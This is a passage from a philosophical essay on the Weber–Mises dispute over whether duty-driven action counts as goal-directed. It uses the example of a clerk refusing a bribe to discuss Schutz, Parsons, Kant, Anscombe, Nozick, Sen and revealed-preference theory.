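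| | Offer of 1,000 | Offer of 6,000 | Signing would save a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who refuses only bribes below 5,000 | Refuses | Signs | Signs |
| Clerk who would sign only to save a life | Refuses | Refuses | Signs |
| Clerk who would never sign | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

(The table assumes that the first clerk, who already treats honesty as one end among several, would also sign to save a life.)

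A defender of Mises could answer that each clerk has a ranking that covers all these situations, and that the rankings differ. This is reasonable, but it brings back Weber's distinction as one between rankings in which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh honesty and rankings in which nothing can. Mises would also have difficulty knowing which kind a person has. He held that only action reveals what people want, and the clerk who would never sign may retire without ever being offered more than 1,000.

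The rescuer presents the same problem. If he wanted the money, he would stay on the bank if someone credibly told him before he jumped that there would be no reward. If another swimmer reached the drowning man first, a rescuer who only wanted the man to survive could stop, but one who felt bound to prove himself a hero might be disappointed. Mises wrote that all of them value the rescue highly at that moment. This is true, but it doesn't help us predict what any of them would do if the situation changed.

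Mises did use evidence of the right kind in one passage of *Human Action*, where he argued that people acting in passion still weigh costs and benefits, because the threat of severe punishment deters even them. If this is correct, it is good reason to think that angry people respond to consequences. But the same test would count against the claim that the clerk who would never sign weighs costs and benefits, since no reward or penalty changes what she does.

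### Reading wants off actions

The second step, that we can know a want only from the action, also exposes Mises to a charge of circularity. Suppose the clerk signs, takes the 1,000 and is ashamed by evening. On Mises's account, she wanted the money more when she signed, and her shame is a criticism of her past behaviour. If she had refused, she would have wanted honesty more, and if she had signed and then burned the money, we could suppose she wanted to show her contempt for it. An observer can always name a want that fits, so "she did what she most wanted" is compatible with anything she might do. It also doesn't explain her choice if the choice is the only evidence of the want.

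Mises quoted with approval a passage in which the philosopher Max Scheler reasons this way. Scheler imagined a traveller who reports meeting people who prefer the unpleasant to the pleasant. Scheler wrote that we would not believe him, and would suppose instead that these people find different things pleasant, have perverted desires, or put up with unpleasantness for the sake of some higher value, "perhaps unknown to us". Mises suggested replacing "pleasant" with "subjectively considered more important". The principle then becomes that people prefer what they consider more important, and it is hard to imagine a traveller's report that would contradict it.

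Mises counted even inconsistent choices as rational. He allowed a person's ranking to change from moment to moment and judged each act by the ranking at that moment, so he could call each of the muddled clerk's losing exchanges rational. His sense of "rational" is therefore less demanding than the choice sense of "goal-directed", which requires a consistent ranking.

Mises excluded from rational action only behaviour that is not action at all, such as pulling one's hand back by reflex when a knife touches it. But people can suppress that reflex, for example to hold still for a surgeon, and Mises thought that someone who could suppress a reflex but lets it happen is acting purposefully. By 1949 he also counted a murderer driven by a subconscious urge as aiming at an end. Turner (2005), in *The Continued Relevance of Weber's Philosophy of Social Science*, describes the resulting claim as true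 by definition: all actions are rational, and anything that is not rational is not properly an action. For Weber, by contrast, the rational model was one of several ways of making conduct intelligible, and whether something counts as an action was a matter of degree.

Mises shares this problem with others. Turner quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we have a clear idea of what would show decision theory to be false. Economists later gave "prefers" some testable content by requiring a person's choices to be consistent with one another, while other theorists proved that one can find a utility function for any behaviour.

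### Mises's a priori defence

Mises did not look for an action that could refute him because he believed there could be none. By 1933, in a chapter reprinted in *The Mises Reader*, he was already calling the phrase "rational action" redundant. He named his general theory of action "praxeology" and, in *Human Action* (1949), compared it with logic and mathematics. Its statements are a priori, meaning that we know them by thinking about the concept of action and that experience can neither confirm nor refute them. They are also purely formal, since they describe the structure of every action and not what any particular person is trying to do.

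Mises anticipated the objection that a theory of this kind can produce only tautologies and so can't tell us anything new. He replied that geometry also produces only tautologies. The concept of a right-angled triangle already contains Pythagoras's theorem, yet people who learn the theorem learn something new. He thought the concept of money contains the quantity theory in the same way, and that economists worked it out only after a long series of failed attempts.

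This is a good answer to the complaint that a priori reasoning is useless, but a weaker one to the charge of circularity. A builder who measures the sides of a triangle as 3, 4 and 6 metres can tell from Pythagoras's theorem that it has no right angle. The theorem helps him because he can measure the sides without already knowing the angles. To use Mises's thesis similarly, we would have to find out what the clerk wants without first seeing what she does, which Mises said was impossible.

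Mises's theory does rule out some explanations of what a person does. He pointed out that a peasant who wants a good harvest may use fertiliser, perform magic rites, go on a pilgrimage or offer a candle to his patron saint. All of these are actions because the peasant believes they will work, whether or not they do. It follows that a person cannot be using a means she believes to be useless. The clerk knows about her colleague, so she cannot be refusing in order to keep the false statement out of the file. Mises would have to look for another end, which his theory always allows.

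A definition also cannot settle the dispute with Weber. Mises could define "end" broadly enough to include the clerk's duty, and everything he deduced about ends would then apply to her. Her honesty would have a cost, for instance, because she gives up 1,000 for it. But this would not show that she treats honesty as the trader treats profit. Mises more or less conceded this when he wrote that his view was enough for a science of action "aside from the character of its goals". Weber had classified actions partly by the character of their goals.

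Callahan's *Reconciling Weber and Mises on Understanding Human Action* (2007) concludes that the two men were asking different questions and did not really conflict. This fits what Mises said about the purpose of his science and is probably the most charitable way to read him. But Mises did not think he and Weber were addressing separate questions. He wrote that Weber's distinction between rational and non-rational action could not be maintained, which is a much stronger claim than that economists can do without it.

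### How Mises's idea of rationality changed

Mises had not always thought that all action was rational. Dekker and Quintas, in *The evolving concept of rationality in the work of Ludwig von Mises*, describe his earlier view of rationality as a historical achievement that depended on money, private property and competition. In 1919 he wrote that a rational economy first became possible when people grew used to money, because calculation requires a common denominator for different values. A year later he argued that a socialist economy could not be rational, because without market prices for the means of production its planners could not work out the cheapest way to produce anything.

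Dekker and Quintas date the change to around 1930 and link it to debates about method and to the rise of socialism and fascism, which had shaken Mises's confidence that history was moving towards reason and peaceful cooperation. From then on, he called an action rational because it had a purpose, rather than because the person used her means efficiently. They point out that this made it hard for him to call any economic system irrational. He kept his argument against socialism by separating the universal theory of action from the study of particular actions. Even in *Human Action*, he contrasted the calculating mind with the daydreamer and the ecstatic visionary.

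The earlier Mises was closer to Weber, and he would have found the clerk harder to classify. In his 1920 article, he acknowledged that some goods, which he called "extra-economic", have no money price and so cannot enter into a monetary calculation. The clerk's honesty is presumably one of them, so she could not have compared it in money terms with what the bribe would buy her.

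## Replies from sociology and the philosophy of action, 1932 to 2000

Mises called the clerk's duty an end, but he defined an end as a better state of affairs that a person hopes to bring about, and this definition fits her badly. Most of the sociologists and philosophers who took up the question changed the definition. Depending on the definition, the clerk's end is the refusal itself or the people who will read the file, or she has no end.

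### The finished act as the end

Alfred Schutz was well placed to judge the dispute because he had studied with Mises in Vienna, belonged to Mises's discussion circle, and greatly admired Weber's writings on method. Weber had defined action as behaviour to which a person attaches a meaning. Schutz thought Weber had not explained what attaching a meaning consists of, and he tried to do so in *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (1932).

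According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz*, Schutz's explanation starts from planning. A person who plans an act imagines it as already completed, in the future perfect tense. Someone who decides to go to the window pictures himself having got up and crossed the room, and then takes the steps that lead there. Schutz called the imagined act the project and reserved the word "action" for behaviour that carries out a project. A reflex therefore doesn't count as an action, and neither does noticing something that catches one's eye.

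The project also determines where one action ends and another begins. *What You Always Wanted to Know about Alfred Schutz*, a column from the Mises Institute, quotes Schutz's example of a woodcutter. An observer can study each blow of the axe separately, or ask the man what he is doing and learn that he works for a lumber company. Likewise, today's refusal may be all the clerk has in mind, or it may be one step in getting through a career without ever signing a falsehood. *Schütz and Marx on Action* argues that Schutz's conception of action requires us to think of agency biographically. This fits a clerk whose refusals last month and today belong to a single undertaking.

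Schutz also distinguished two kinds of motive. The "in-order-to" motive is the person's project, which lies in the future. The "because" motive is whatever led him to adopt the project, and he can find it only by looking back. In an example from EBSCO's article on Schutz, a person opens an umbrella in order to stay dry, and because he sees the rain and knows what it does to clothes. A bank robber's childhood may help to explain why he took up robbery, but he isn't thinking about it while he plans a robbery.

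This bears on Mises's claim that people act to remove a felt uneasiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schutz classed that uneasiness as a because-motive, meaning that a person adopts the project first and discovers the dissatisfaction behind it afterwards. The clerk may well have felt uneasy when the man put the money on her desk, and that may be part of why she refused, but it doesn't follow that she refused in order to get rid of the uneasiness. The example of the pill that removes guilt tested the same point.

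Interpreters disagree about which side Schutz took. The column from the Mises Institute places him on Mises's side because he thought every actor has a goal and adopts means that seem suitable to it. Turner also places him with Mises, saying he treated all action as rational by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schutz agreed with Mises that economists should describe preferences without judging them, but he defended Weber's types against the charge that they were too tied to particular periods. He also treated economic action as one kind of action within an everyday life that contains many other motives, whereas Mises considered all action economic.

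The conflict here is smaller than it seems, because an end in Schutz's sense is just the completed act that anyone acting on a plan has in view. The clerk who refuses the bribe has an end in this sense too, but she has no further end beyond having refused. A clerk who takes the bribe does have further ends, since he signs to get the 1,000 and wants the 1,000 to mend his roof. Mises's conclusion that every action has an end is therefore compatible with Weber's distinction.

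But her own reason, "because it would be dishonest", doesn't fit either kind of motive very well. It refers to a feature of the act she is considering, and Schutz's scheme has no obvious place for that because it sorts motives into what came before and what will come after. Her reason doesn't refer to a past event that made her the person she is, and rewording it as "in order not to be dishonest" only restates the project.

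### A future that the act makes different

Talcott Parsons, Weber's American translator, defined the end of an action as a future state of affairs. In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), he divided behaviour into "unit acts". According to the University of Regina's *Theories of Action and Praxis* (2003), each unit act has an actor, an end, a situation, and norms that guide the actor's choice of means. The situation consists of conditions that the actor can't control and means that she can.

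Parsons added that an end, strictly speaking, is only the difference between the future a person aims at and the future that would have happened had she not acted. If a farmer hopes to have his barn full by September, his end is the full barn and doesn't include the arrival of September, which would happen whether or not he acted.

Under this subtraction, the honest clerk has no end, although the clerk who takes the bribe has one. Parsons's baseline is what would have happened without her intervention. If she had fainted at her desk, the colleague would have signed, the false statement would have gone into the file without her name on it, and she would still be without the 1,000. Refusing leads to the same future, so keeping her name off the page does not count as her end, even though the page would have carried her name had she signed.

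The clerk cares about who does the signing, and we can't describe that as a future state without mentioning the act. A defender of Parsons could compare refusing with signing, and point out that signing puts her name on the page and refusing does not. But if the colleague forges her signature, her name is on the page even though she has not signed a falsehood. And if she signs but the page is destroyed before anyone reads it, she has still done what she thinks she must not do.

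In Parsons's scheme, her honesty could also be classed as a norm. She wants money for the roof as much as anyone, but honesty rules out one way of getting it. It is then a rule about how she may pursue her ends, rather than one of those ends. This is a natural description of how honesty works for most people most of the time, and I suspect many readers would have expected Parsons to adopt it.

In a note to his 1947 translation of Weber, Parsons distinguished Weber's two types of rational action by how absolutely the person holds her value. A value-rational person may choose her means efficiently, but realising the value is all that matters to her, so she doesn't weigh it against other ends or consider what she must sacrifice for it. Like Mises, Parsons thought of duty as something to realise, but he kept the distinction between ends that people weigh against each other and an end that they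 don't.

### Without consequences, or without ends

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas adopted a suggestion by the sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter about how Weber's four types of action are related. A fully instrumental actor considers her means, her ends, the values from which she selects her ends, and the consequences. Each of the other three types leaves out one more of these than the type before it.

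| | Means | Ends | Values | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentally rational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value-rational | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Affectual | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Traditional | Yes | No | No | No |

The scheme suits a clerk who sets out to expose whoever is falsifying the files. Her values determine her goal, she has to work out how to reach it, and she doesn't consider what the scandal will do to the office. The scheme suits a clerk who merely refuses to falsify them much less well. She has no means distinct from her end, so attributing both to her seems a formality. She has also considered the consequences and knows exactly what they are, but she doesn't base her decision on them.

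Another problem with arranging the types in this order is that it makes value-rational action look like an incomplete form of instrumental action, whereas Weber thought conduct could become more rational in more than one way.

Habermas was dissatisfied with the typology because he thought it started from a solitary person with a purpose. In his own classification, "normatively regulated" action is a separate type, in which the members of a group comply with a norm they share. We assess such an act by asking whether it conforms to the norm and whether the norm is right, whereas we assess purposive action by asking whether it worked. The clerk's action seems to fit this type better, although she might be the only person in her office who accepts the norm.

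In *Le sens des valeurs* (1999) and several essays, the French sociologist Raymond Boudon gave an account of value-rationality that does not require an end. He called it "axiological rationality" and took it to mean acting on a judgement for which one sees strong reasons. The reasons may concern results, but they need not. For example, people condemn plagiarism even when it helps the original writer by bringing readers to the work, because the plagiarist claims credit for what someone else did.

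The clerk can give a reason of this kind, because signing the statement would mean vouching for something she knows to be false. Boudon also required that a person be able to believe that others would find her reasons convincing, and the clerk presumably can.

Weber's inquisitor is harder to fit into Boudon's account. Boudon must either exclude a man who simply feels called to burn heretics or count the call as a strong reason given what people around him believe. He generally preferred to count it, which makes the meaning of "strong" rather loose.

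Even so, Boudon's account shows that the clerk responds to reasons, which talk of ends tends to hide. She will sign the statement if someone shows her that it is true after all, and she may sign it if someone convinces her that a signature in this office records only that the clerk has seen the page. An observer who varied only the rewards and penalties could easily miss this.

### Ends to be produced and ends to be respected

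All these writers except Boudon assumed that an end is something a person's action completes or brings about. Immanuel Kant had already questioned this in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Some ends are things to be produced, such as a house, but people can also act for the sake of something that already exists. Kant's example was the rational nature in a person. He said that we must think of such an end negatively, as something we must never act against.

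The people who will read the file are ends of this sort. The clerk refuses for their sake because signing would deceive them, and she need not expect her refusal to leave them better informed. This also explains why she turned down the employer who offered to hire an auditor if she signed one false statement. Accepting would make sense if her end were something to be produced, such as a large number of readers with true beliefs, but she has no quantity to increase if her end is the readers themselves, to whom she owes respect.

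Kant's distinction resolves much of the dispute over the word "end". Mises was right that the clerk acts for an end, provided that "end" covers both of Kant's kinds, and Weber was right that she doesn't act for a result. But Mises was wrong to suppose that whatever a person acts for must be something her action is meant to bring about. Duty was also an odd choice for the clerk's end, since on Kant's view she acts *from* duty and *for* people.

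One objection is that the readers will be misled even if the clerk refuses, so if she cares about them, it seems strange for her to refuse and do nothing more. Kant would reply that she has more than one duty to them. The duty not to deceive them is strict, while the duty to help them leaves her some choice about how and how much. Refusing satisfies the strict duty, but she may still be failing in the other if she never warns anybody.

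One can accept the distinction without taking it as far as Kant did. In an essay of 1797, he argued that a person must not lie even to a murderer who asks where her friend is hiding. This is close to the position of the clerk who would not sign even to save a life. Most people who agree that persons are ends to be respected think this also applies to the friend, whom the lie might protect.

### Looking back, and expressing a value

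G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a simpler reason to doubt that every motive aims at a future result. When someone asks a man why he killed another, he may answer, "Because he killed my brother." The killing is itself the revenge, not a means of obtaining it, even though we could say that he acted in order to get revenge. Anscombe called revenge a backward-looking motive, along with gratitude, remorse and pity.

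These motives differ from Schutz's because-motives, although both involve the past. The robber's childhood may have influenced him even if he never thinks about it. The avenger has his brother's death in mind as he acts, sees it as a wrong, and means to do harm in return, so the death is a reason from his own point of view.

If the clerk swore an oath when she took her post, "because I swore to" is a backward-looking motive for refusing. If she didn't, her motive belongs to another of Anscombe's categories, motives that put an act in a certain light, such as love of truth. Someone who says the clerk refused out of love of truth is telling people how to see the refusal, and leaves open whether it had a purpose. But the same description could fit a clerk who would have signed for 6,000, so we can infer little from it about what she would do next.

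Michael Stocker developed a similar idea in "Values and Purposes" (1981) by distinguishing acting out of friendship from acting for the sake of friendship. A man who sits with a sick friend because he calculates that the friendship needs upkeep is acting for the sake of friendship, and the friend would be a little hurt to find out. Someone who sits there out of friendship also has purposes, such as fetching water, but a paid nurse has those too, so a complete list of purposes would leave out what makes it an act of friendship. The clerk likewise acts out of honesty, whereas someone acting for the sake of honesty might well have taken the auditor.

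Stocker's friend still has some purpose at each moment. Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) goes further and describes intentional acts that have no purpose beyond themselves. People jump for joy, or ruffle the hair of someone they love. A woman who hates her rival scratches out the eyes in the rival's photograph. She does it intentionally, but she doesn't believe that it will hurt the rival, and we would have to invent a goal for the scratching to serve.

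Hursthouse's cases are good evidence that intentional action doesn't require a further goal. They are much weaker evidence about the clerk, because they depend on the person being in the grip of an emotion, whereas the clerk is calm and has a policy. The woman with the photograph, for example, belongs to Weber's affectual type and may feel silly later about what she did.

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) also applies to calm people. On her theory, we value things in different ways. We may love, respect or admire them, or merely use them. An act is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes we have good reason to hold, and states of affairs matter mainly because the people we care about have a stake in them. On this account, the clerk refuses to sign because signing would express contempt for the readers.

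For Anderson, consequences still matter through the people they affect, so she can account more easily for the clerk who would sign to save a life than for the one who would never sign. The clerk also needs to express care for the person in danger, and letting someone die would be an odd way to express respect for a file's readers.

"Expressing" suggests an audience, and the clerk has none. If she were trying to send a message, she would have an ordinary goal and would be failing to achieve it. Anderson and the others need the sense in which someone who cries alone expresses grief. But in that sense, "the refusal expressed her honesty" means little more than "she refused because she was honest", which we already knew. Anderson can add that signing would express contempt because offices have conventions under which a signature vouches for what is above it. That is useful, though it is very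 similar to the reason Boudon would have given.

### Symbolic utility

Robert Nozick tried to bring this sort of motive into decision theory. He began with the problem of temptation in a 1991 lecture, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*. He drew on the psychologist George Ainslie's observation that people discount future rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences. In the morning, a dieter prefers being thin next year to eating a snack at four o'clock. At five to four she prefers the snack, and by evening she wishes she had not eaten it.

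A principle such as "never eat snacks between meals" helps a dieter because it makes each snack stand for all of them. One snack does almost no harm, but if she treats eating it as eating every one, she counts the harm of them all against it. Nozick thought this explained why principles cover all acts of a kind. Nobody has a principle of doing something 15 per cent of the time, so a teacher who wants to give few top marks adopts the principle of grading *every* class on a curve.

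By the same reasoning, signing one false statement would stand for signing whenever doing so benefits the clerk. The connection is partly causal. Nozick pointed out that a person who breaks a principle expects to break it again and is also more likely to, since one obstacle is gone and she may be discouraged. Her other principles may weaken too, and he suggested that duties might carry the most weight where breaking them would have this effect. So far, the clerk has a good instrumental reason to refuse, which is to protect her future honesty.

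Most of that reason disappears if the man comes on her last afternoon before retirement, when nobody will ask her to sign anything again. Her honesty outside the office might still suffer, but that risk seems too small to outweigh 1,000. If she refuses anyway, the causal story doesn't explain why.

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick added a connection that requires no effects. An act can symbolise something a person values or abhors, and its symbolic utility is the value that it takes on from what it symbolises. He combined this with two more familiar quantities into what he called the decision-value of an act A:

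DV(A) = W<sub>c</sub> × CEU(A) + W<sub>e</sub> × EEU(A) + W<sub>s</sub> × SU(A)

CEU is causal expected utility, which counts what the act is likely to bring about. EEU is evidential expected utility, which counts what is likely to be true given that the person does the act, even if the act is only a sign of it. SU is symbolic utility. The three W's are weights that reflect how much confidence the person has in each way of deciding.

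The causal and evidential terms can differ, as they did for the Calvinists whom Weber described. They believed that God had already decided whom to save, so hard work could not earn them salvation. But they took hard work as a sign that they were among the saved, and they worked to get that assurance. Elster, in his chapter of the *Companion* edited by Turner, regards this confusion of signs with causes as a paradigm of irrationality. Nozick was willing to give signs some weight. A clerk who refuses the bribe in order to have proof of her own honesty is likewise acting to produce a sign.

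The formula can be applied to the retiring clerk with some invented numbers. Suppose the 1,000 has a causal utility of 10 and an evidential utility of 10 for her, signing has a symbolic utility of −40, and refusing has a utility of zero on all three counts. If the weights on causal, evidential and symbolic utility are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the decision-value of signing is 5 + 2 − 12, or −5, and she refuses. If the man offers 6,000 instead, and six times the money is worth six times as much to her, the decision-value is 30 + 12 − 12, or 30, and she signs. The lowest offer she would accept is a little over 1,700.

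So the formula describes someone who weighs honesty heavily among other considerations. It doesn't describe a clerk who refuses every sum if the value she places on money grows without limit, because a large enough sum would then outweigh any finite number we assign to the symbolic term.

I am also not sure that symbolism fits the clerk's case. Nozick suggested that by acting ethically a person may symbolise being a rational creature who gives laws to herself, but the clerk has probably never thought of this. She objects to signing because it would be dishonest, and a dishonest act doesn't need to symbolise dishonesty. Symbolic utility seems better suited to a man who won't step on his country's flag.

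In *Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* (2008), Wesley Cooper concluded that symbolic utility belongs to the apparatus from which theorists construct expected utility and is not reducible to it. Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to measure a person's utilities by offering her gambles. The method has to start from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. If the clerk's holiday in Cardiff depended instead on whether she signed a false statement, her answer would reflect her view of signing as well as her view of Cardiff. Cooper compared symbolic utility to Ramsey's non-neutral propositions. If he is right, a theorist needs to know what the clerk objects to for its own sake before measuring her utilities, and can't then use the measurements to explain the objection away.

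### Whether every motive includes a goal

Michael Smith gave the most careful argument on the other side in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987). The theory is named after David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

1. To have a reason that motivates you is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.

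The idea of fit goes back to an example of Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's. Smith explained the difference by what each state tends to make a person do. A person's belief that the file is empty tends to disappear when she opens it and sees a statement, but her desire that it be empty tends to survive and inclines her to take the statement out.

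The honest clerk easily passes Smith's test. She desires not to sign a falsehood, and she believes that if she refuses, she will not have signed one. The world fits her desire as long as she doesn't sign, so by Smith's argument she has a goal. But the belief that is supposed to connect her act to the goal has almost no content. She needs to know only that refusing to sign is a way of not signing, whereas a thirsty man needs to know that there is water in the jug.

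Thomas Nagel had argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some desires follow trivially from the fact that a consideration has moved someone. If the clerk refused because signing would be dishonest, of course she wanted to refuse, but that desire adds nothing to the explanation. Smith could reply that his argument concerns what it is to be motivated, and that a desire that arises from a moral judgement is still a desire. This seems correct, and it makes Smith's conclusion compatible with nearly everything Weber believed about the dutiful person, since Weber never denied that she wants to do her duty.

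Whether everyone who acts has a desire depends on how broadly we use "desire". Donald Davidson, whom Smith partly followed, explained actions by a belief together with a "pro attitude", which he expressly took to include moral views and principles. Since pro attitudes include principles, it is unsurprising that everyone who acts has one. Turner compares Davidson's account with Weber's, in which the reason and the attitude are combined in a recognisable type, such as acting from anger or from duty.

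One can still ask whether a clerk's desire affects anything besides her refusals. A clerk who lives on less than her salary so that no bribe will ever be hard to refuse is taking steps to ensure that she never signs a falsehood. She behaves like someone with a goal, and an observer could use Smith's description to predict things about her household budget. Another clerk takes no such precautions and just says no whenever someone asks. Smith would say that she has a goal too, but an observer who credited her only with a rule would predict the same conduct.

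### A duty that requires planning

The clerk is a simple case, because she can perform her duty by sitting still. Elster used revenge to show that some duties require planning. In societies with blood feuds, he observed, a man may regard revenge as unconditional, yet need great tactical skill to carry it out. If someone has insulted his sister while he was away, he first has to track the offender down. He uses means-end reasoning at every stage to get revenge, but he doesn't seek revenge as a means to anything else.

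Elster distinguished several things that might be going on when one man harms another for having harmed him. He may be lashing out in a rage. He may be in a rage and planning carefully. He may want only to deter other people from trying the same thing, in which case he is acting instrumentally from beginning to end, and would presumably stay at home if he could be sure that nobody would hear about it. He may think it his duty and have the offender in front of him, so that he has nothing to plan. Or he may think it his duty and have to hunt for the man. Only this last avenger is both value-rational and instrumentally rational, and Turner's *Companion* has few passages that are more useful for the dispute with Mises. (Elster thought an economist could represent such an absolute duty as a lexicographic preference.)

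This avenger satisfies the outcome sense of "goal-directed" without the clerk's complications. If the bridge is down, he takes another road, and if his enemy has moved to the coast, he goes there. He also satisfies Weber's description, since nothing he could learn about the harm to himself, or to his family when the other side retaliates, would persuade him to turn back. A person can therefore disregard consequences when deciding *whether* to do something and still pay close attention to them when deciding *how*.

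Still, the avenger is trying to do more than produce a result. Suppose he wants to avenge the killing of his brother, as in Anscombe's example, but the killer dies of a fever the night before the avenger arrives. The avenger has then failed, even though he wanted the killer dead and the killer is dead.

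## Preference, commitment and the testing of rational choice, 1938 to 2012

While philosophers and sociologists argued about what a dutiful person has in mind, many economists tried to avoid the question. They wanted to make "people choose what they prefer" a claim that evidence could contradict, without relying on people's accounts of their own thoughts. Mises also held that we know wants only from actions, but he judged each choice on its own, which made the claim impossible to contradict. These economists instead compared a person's choices with one another.

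### Consistency between choices

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in a 1938 paper on consumer behaviour, and by 1948 he was calling it "revealed preference". If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Samuelson required that she never buy the rejected basket when she could have afforded the one she chose before. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference.

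Suppose a loaf costs 1 and a packet of tea costs 2, and the clerk spends 10 on two loaves and four packets of tea. Four loaves and two packets would have cost 8. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends 10 on four loaves and two packets, although last week's basket would now cost only 8. No fixed ranking explains why she passed over the cheaper basket both times, unless she is indifferent between the two and doesn't mind wasting 2.

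An observer can discover that a shopper has broken the axiom without asking her anything, but only if prices change in the right way. If prices stay the same and her wages double, she can spend all her money on anything she likes without breaking the axiom, because she could not have afforded this week's basket last week. A shopper who does break it may just have stopped liking tea, so the axiom tests whether she has a ranking only if we assume that her tastes haven't changed.

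Later theorists extended the idea from shopping to choices of any kind. Their basic condition, called contraction consistency, is that a person who chooses an option from a menu must still choose it when other options are removed. In a well-known story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser breaks this condition in a restaurant. The waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she comes back to say that there is cherry pie too, he changes his order to blueberry.

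If a person always picks exactly one option, and we know what she would pick from every possible menu, this condition holds exactly when a single ranking accounts for all her choices. The choice sense of "goal-directed" therefore has a test that people can fail. The honest clerk seems to pass easily, since she refuses to sign whenever refusing is an option, however many bribes are also on offer.

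### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) attacked how economists used such preferences. They inferred from a person's choice that she preferred what she chose, and then treated her preference as a measure of her welfare. He pointed out that these definitions make everyone, egoist or altruist, appear to be pursuing their own interests.

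Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others can move someone to act. A person acts from sympathy if other people's fortunes affect her own welfare. For example, if hearing about torture makes her ill, helping to stop it will make her feel better. She acts from commitment if hearing about it doesn't make her personally worse off, but she thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe his whole argument as depending on the distinction between these two motives and narrow self-interest.

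In Sen's main definition, a person acts from commitment when she chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than another available act. The definition depends on what she believes, so someone who takes a job that makes him miserable has not acted from commitment if he expected to enjoy it. The clerk fits the definition if she expects to be worse off without the 1,000, even after allowing for the guilt she would feel about signing. The pill that removes guilt would help to establish whether she expects this.

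A person's duty can also be in her own interest. Sen allowed for this by extending commitment to cases where a person does what is best for her but would have done the same in at least one situation where it wasn't. A clerk who knows that the auditors would catch her can still be refusing from commitment, provided she would also have refused if there had been no auditors. For Sen, as for Weber, whether she acts from commitment depends partly on what she would do in circumstances that haven't arisen.

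He illustrated the difference with a joke about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair and says he would have taken the small one. "Then you've got what you wanted," says his friend. The friend is right if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. But if he would have taken it only out of good manners, he wanted the large apple and has reason to be annoyed.

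*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes the essay's statement that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". An economist who equates choice with welfare will infer from the clerk's refusal that she is better off without the money, though she would not think so herself, and that someone would have to pay her more than 1,000 to compensate her for signing.

The economist John Harsanyi had already described people as having two rankings, one for their ethical preferences and one for their personal ones. *Amartya Sen's commitments* explains why Sen considered this an advance but not a solution, because we still can't tell what a person will do when her two rankings conflict, as the clerk's do. Sen suggested that people can also rank their rankings. The clerk may wish that she cared less about money, and think better of a person who could refuse it without a struggle.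 This describes her more realistically but makes her harder to test, since an observer who sees her refuse can't tell which ranking she acted on.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, later questioned the consistency condition itself. He argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Unlike statements, which can contradict each other on their own, choices conflict only given some view of what the person is trying to do.

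*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes and analyses his example of a polite guest at a dinner table who would like an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one. If we describe her options by what she eats, she breaks the condition as follows.

1. The basket holds two apples, A and B. Her options are to eat nothing, to eat A or to eat B, and she eats A.
2. On another evening, the basket holds only A. Her options are to eat nothing or to eat A. Both were on the larger menu.
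3. She chose A from the larger menu, so the condition requires her to choose it from the smaller one.
4. She eats nothing.

No ranking of these options explains both choices, because she ranks A above choosing nothing on one evening and below it on the other. Bossert and Suzumura note that the two choices also violate the weak axiom and most of the other standard conditions. Her choices have the same pattern as Morgenbesser's, yet most people would find hers sensible.

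The inconsistency disappears if we describe the options by what she does to the basket. When it holds two apples, she can take nothing or take one and leave one. When it holds one, she can take nothing or take the last apple. Her choices on both evenings fit a single ranking, in which taking one and leaving one is best, taking nothing is second and taking the last apple is worst. The condition doesn't require her to take the apple on the second evening, because the option she chose on the first is no longer available.

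Redescribing the options can, however, make the test impossible to fail. "Take the last apple" passes because the condition applies only to menus that share options, and the new description leaves these two menus with less in common. We could explain Morgenbesser's order the same way, by saying that blueberry pie in a restaurant with cherry pie is a different option from blueberry pie in a restaurant without it. Once every dish on every menu counts as a separate option, no two menus overlap and nobody's choices can be inconsistent. Some philosophers later extended redescription to a person's entire history.

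Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the simple descriptions and add a list of the choices that a norm forbids, each consisting of a menu and an option that one may not choose from it. For the guest, the only entry is eating A when the only alternative is eating nothing. A person's choices are rational relative to the norm if, under some ranking, she chooses from each menu exactly those permitted options that rank at least as high as every other permitted option. The guest's choices meet this condition under a ranking that puts A above B and B above eating nothing. On the second evening the norm forbids A, so eating nothing is the only permitted option.

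People can still fail this version of the test. Suppose the guest takes A from a basket of three apples but takes nothing from a basket of two. The norm against taking the last apple permits her to take A in both cases, so neither the norm nor any ranking can explain the difference. We would have to give her a stricter norm, say against taking either of the last two.

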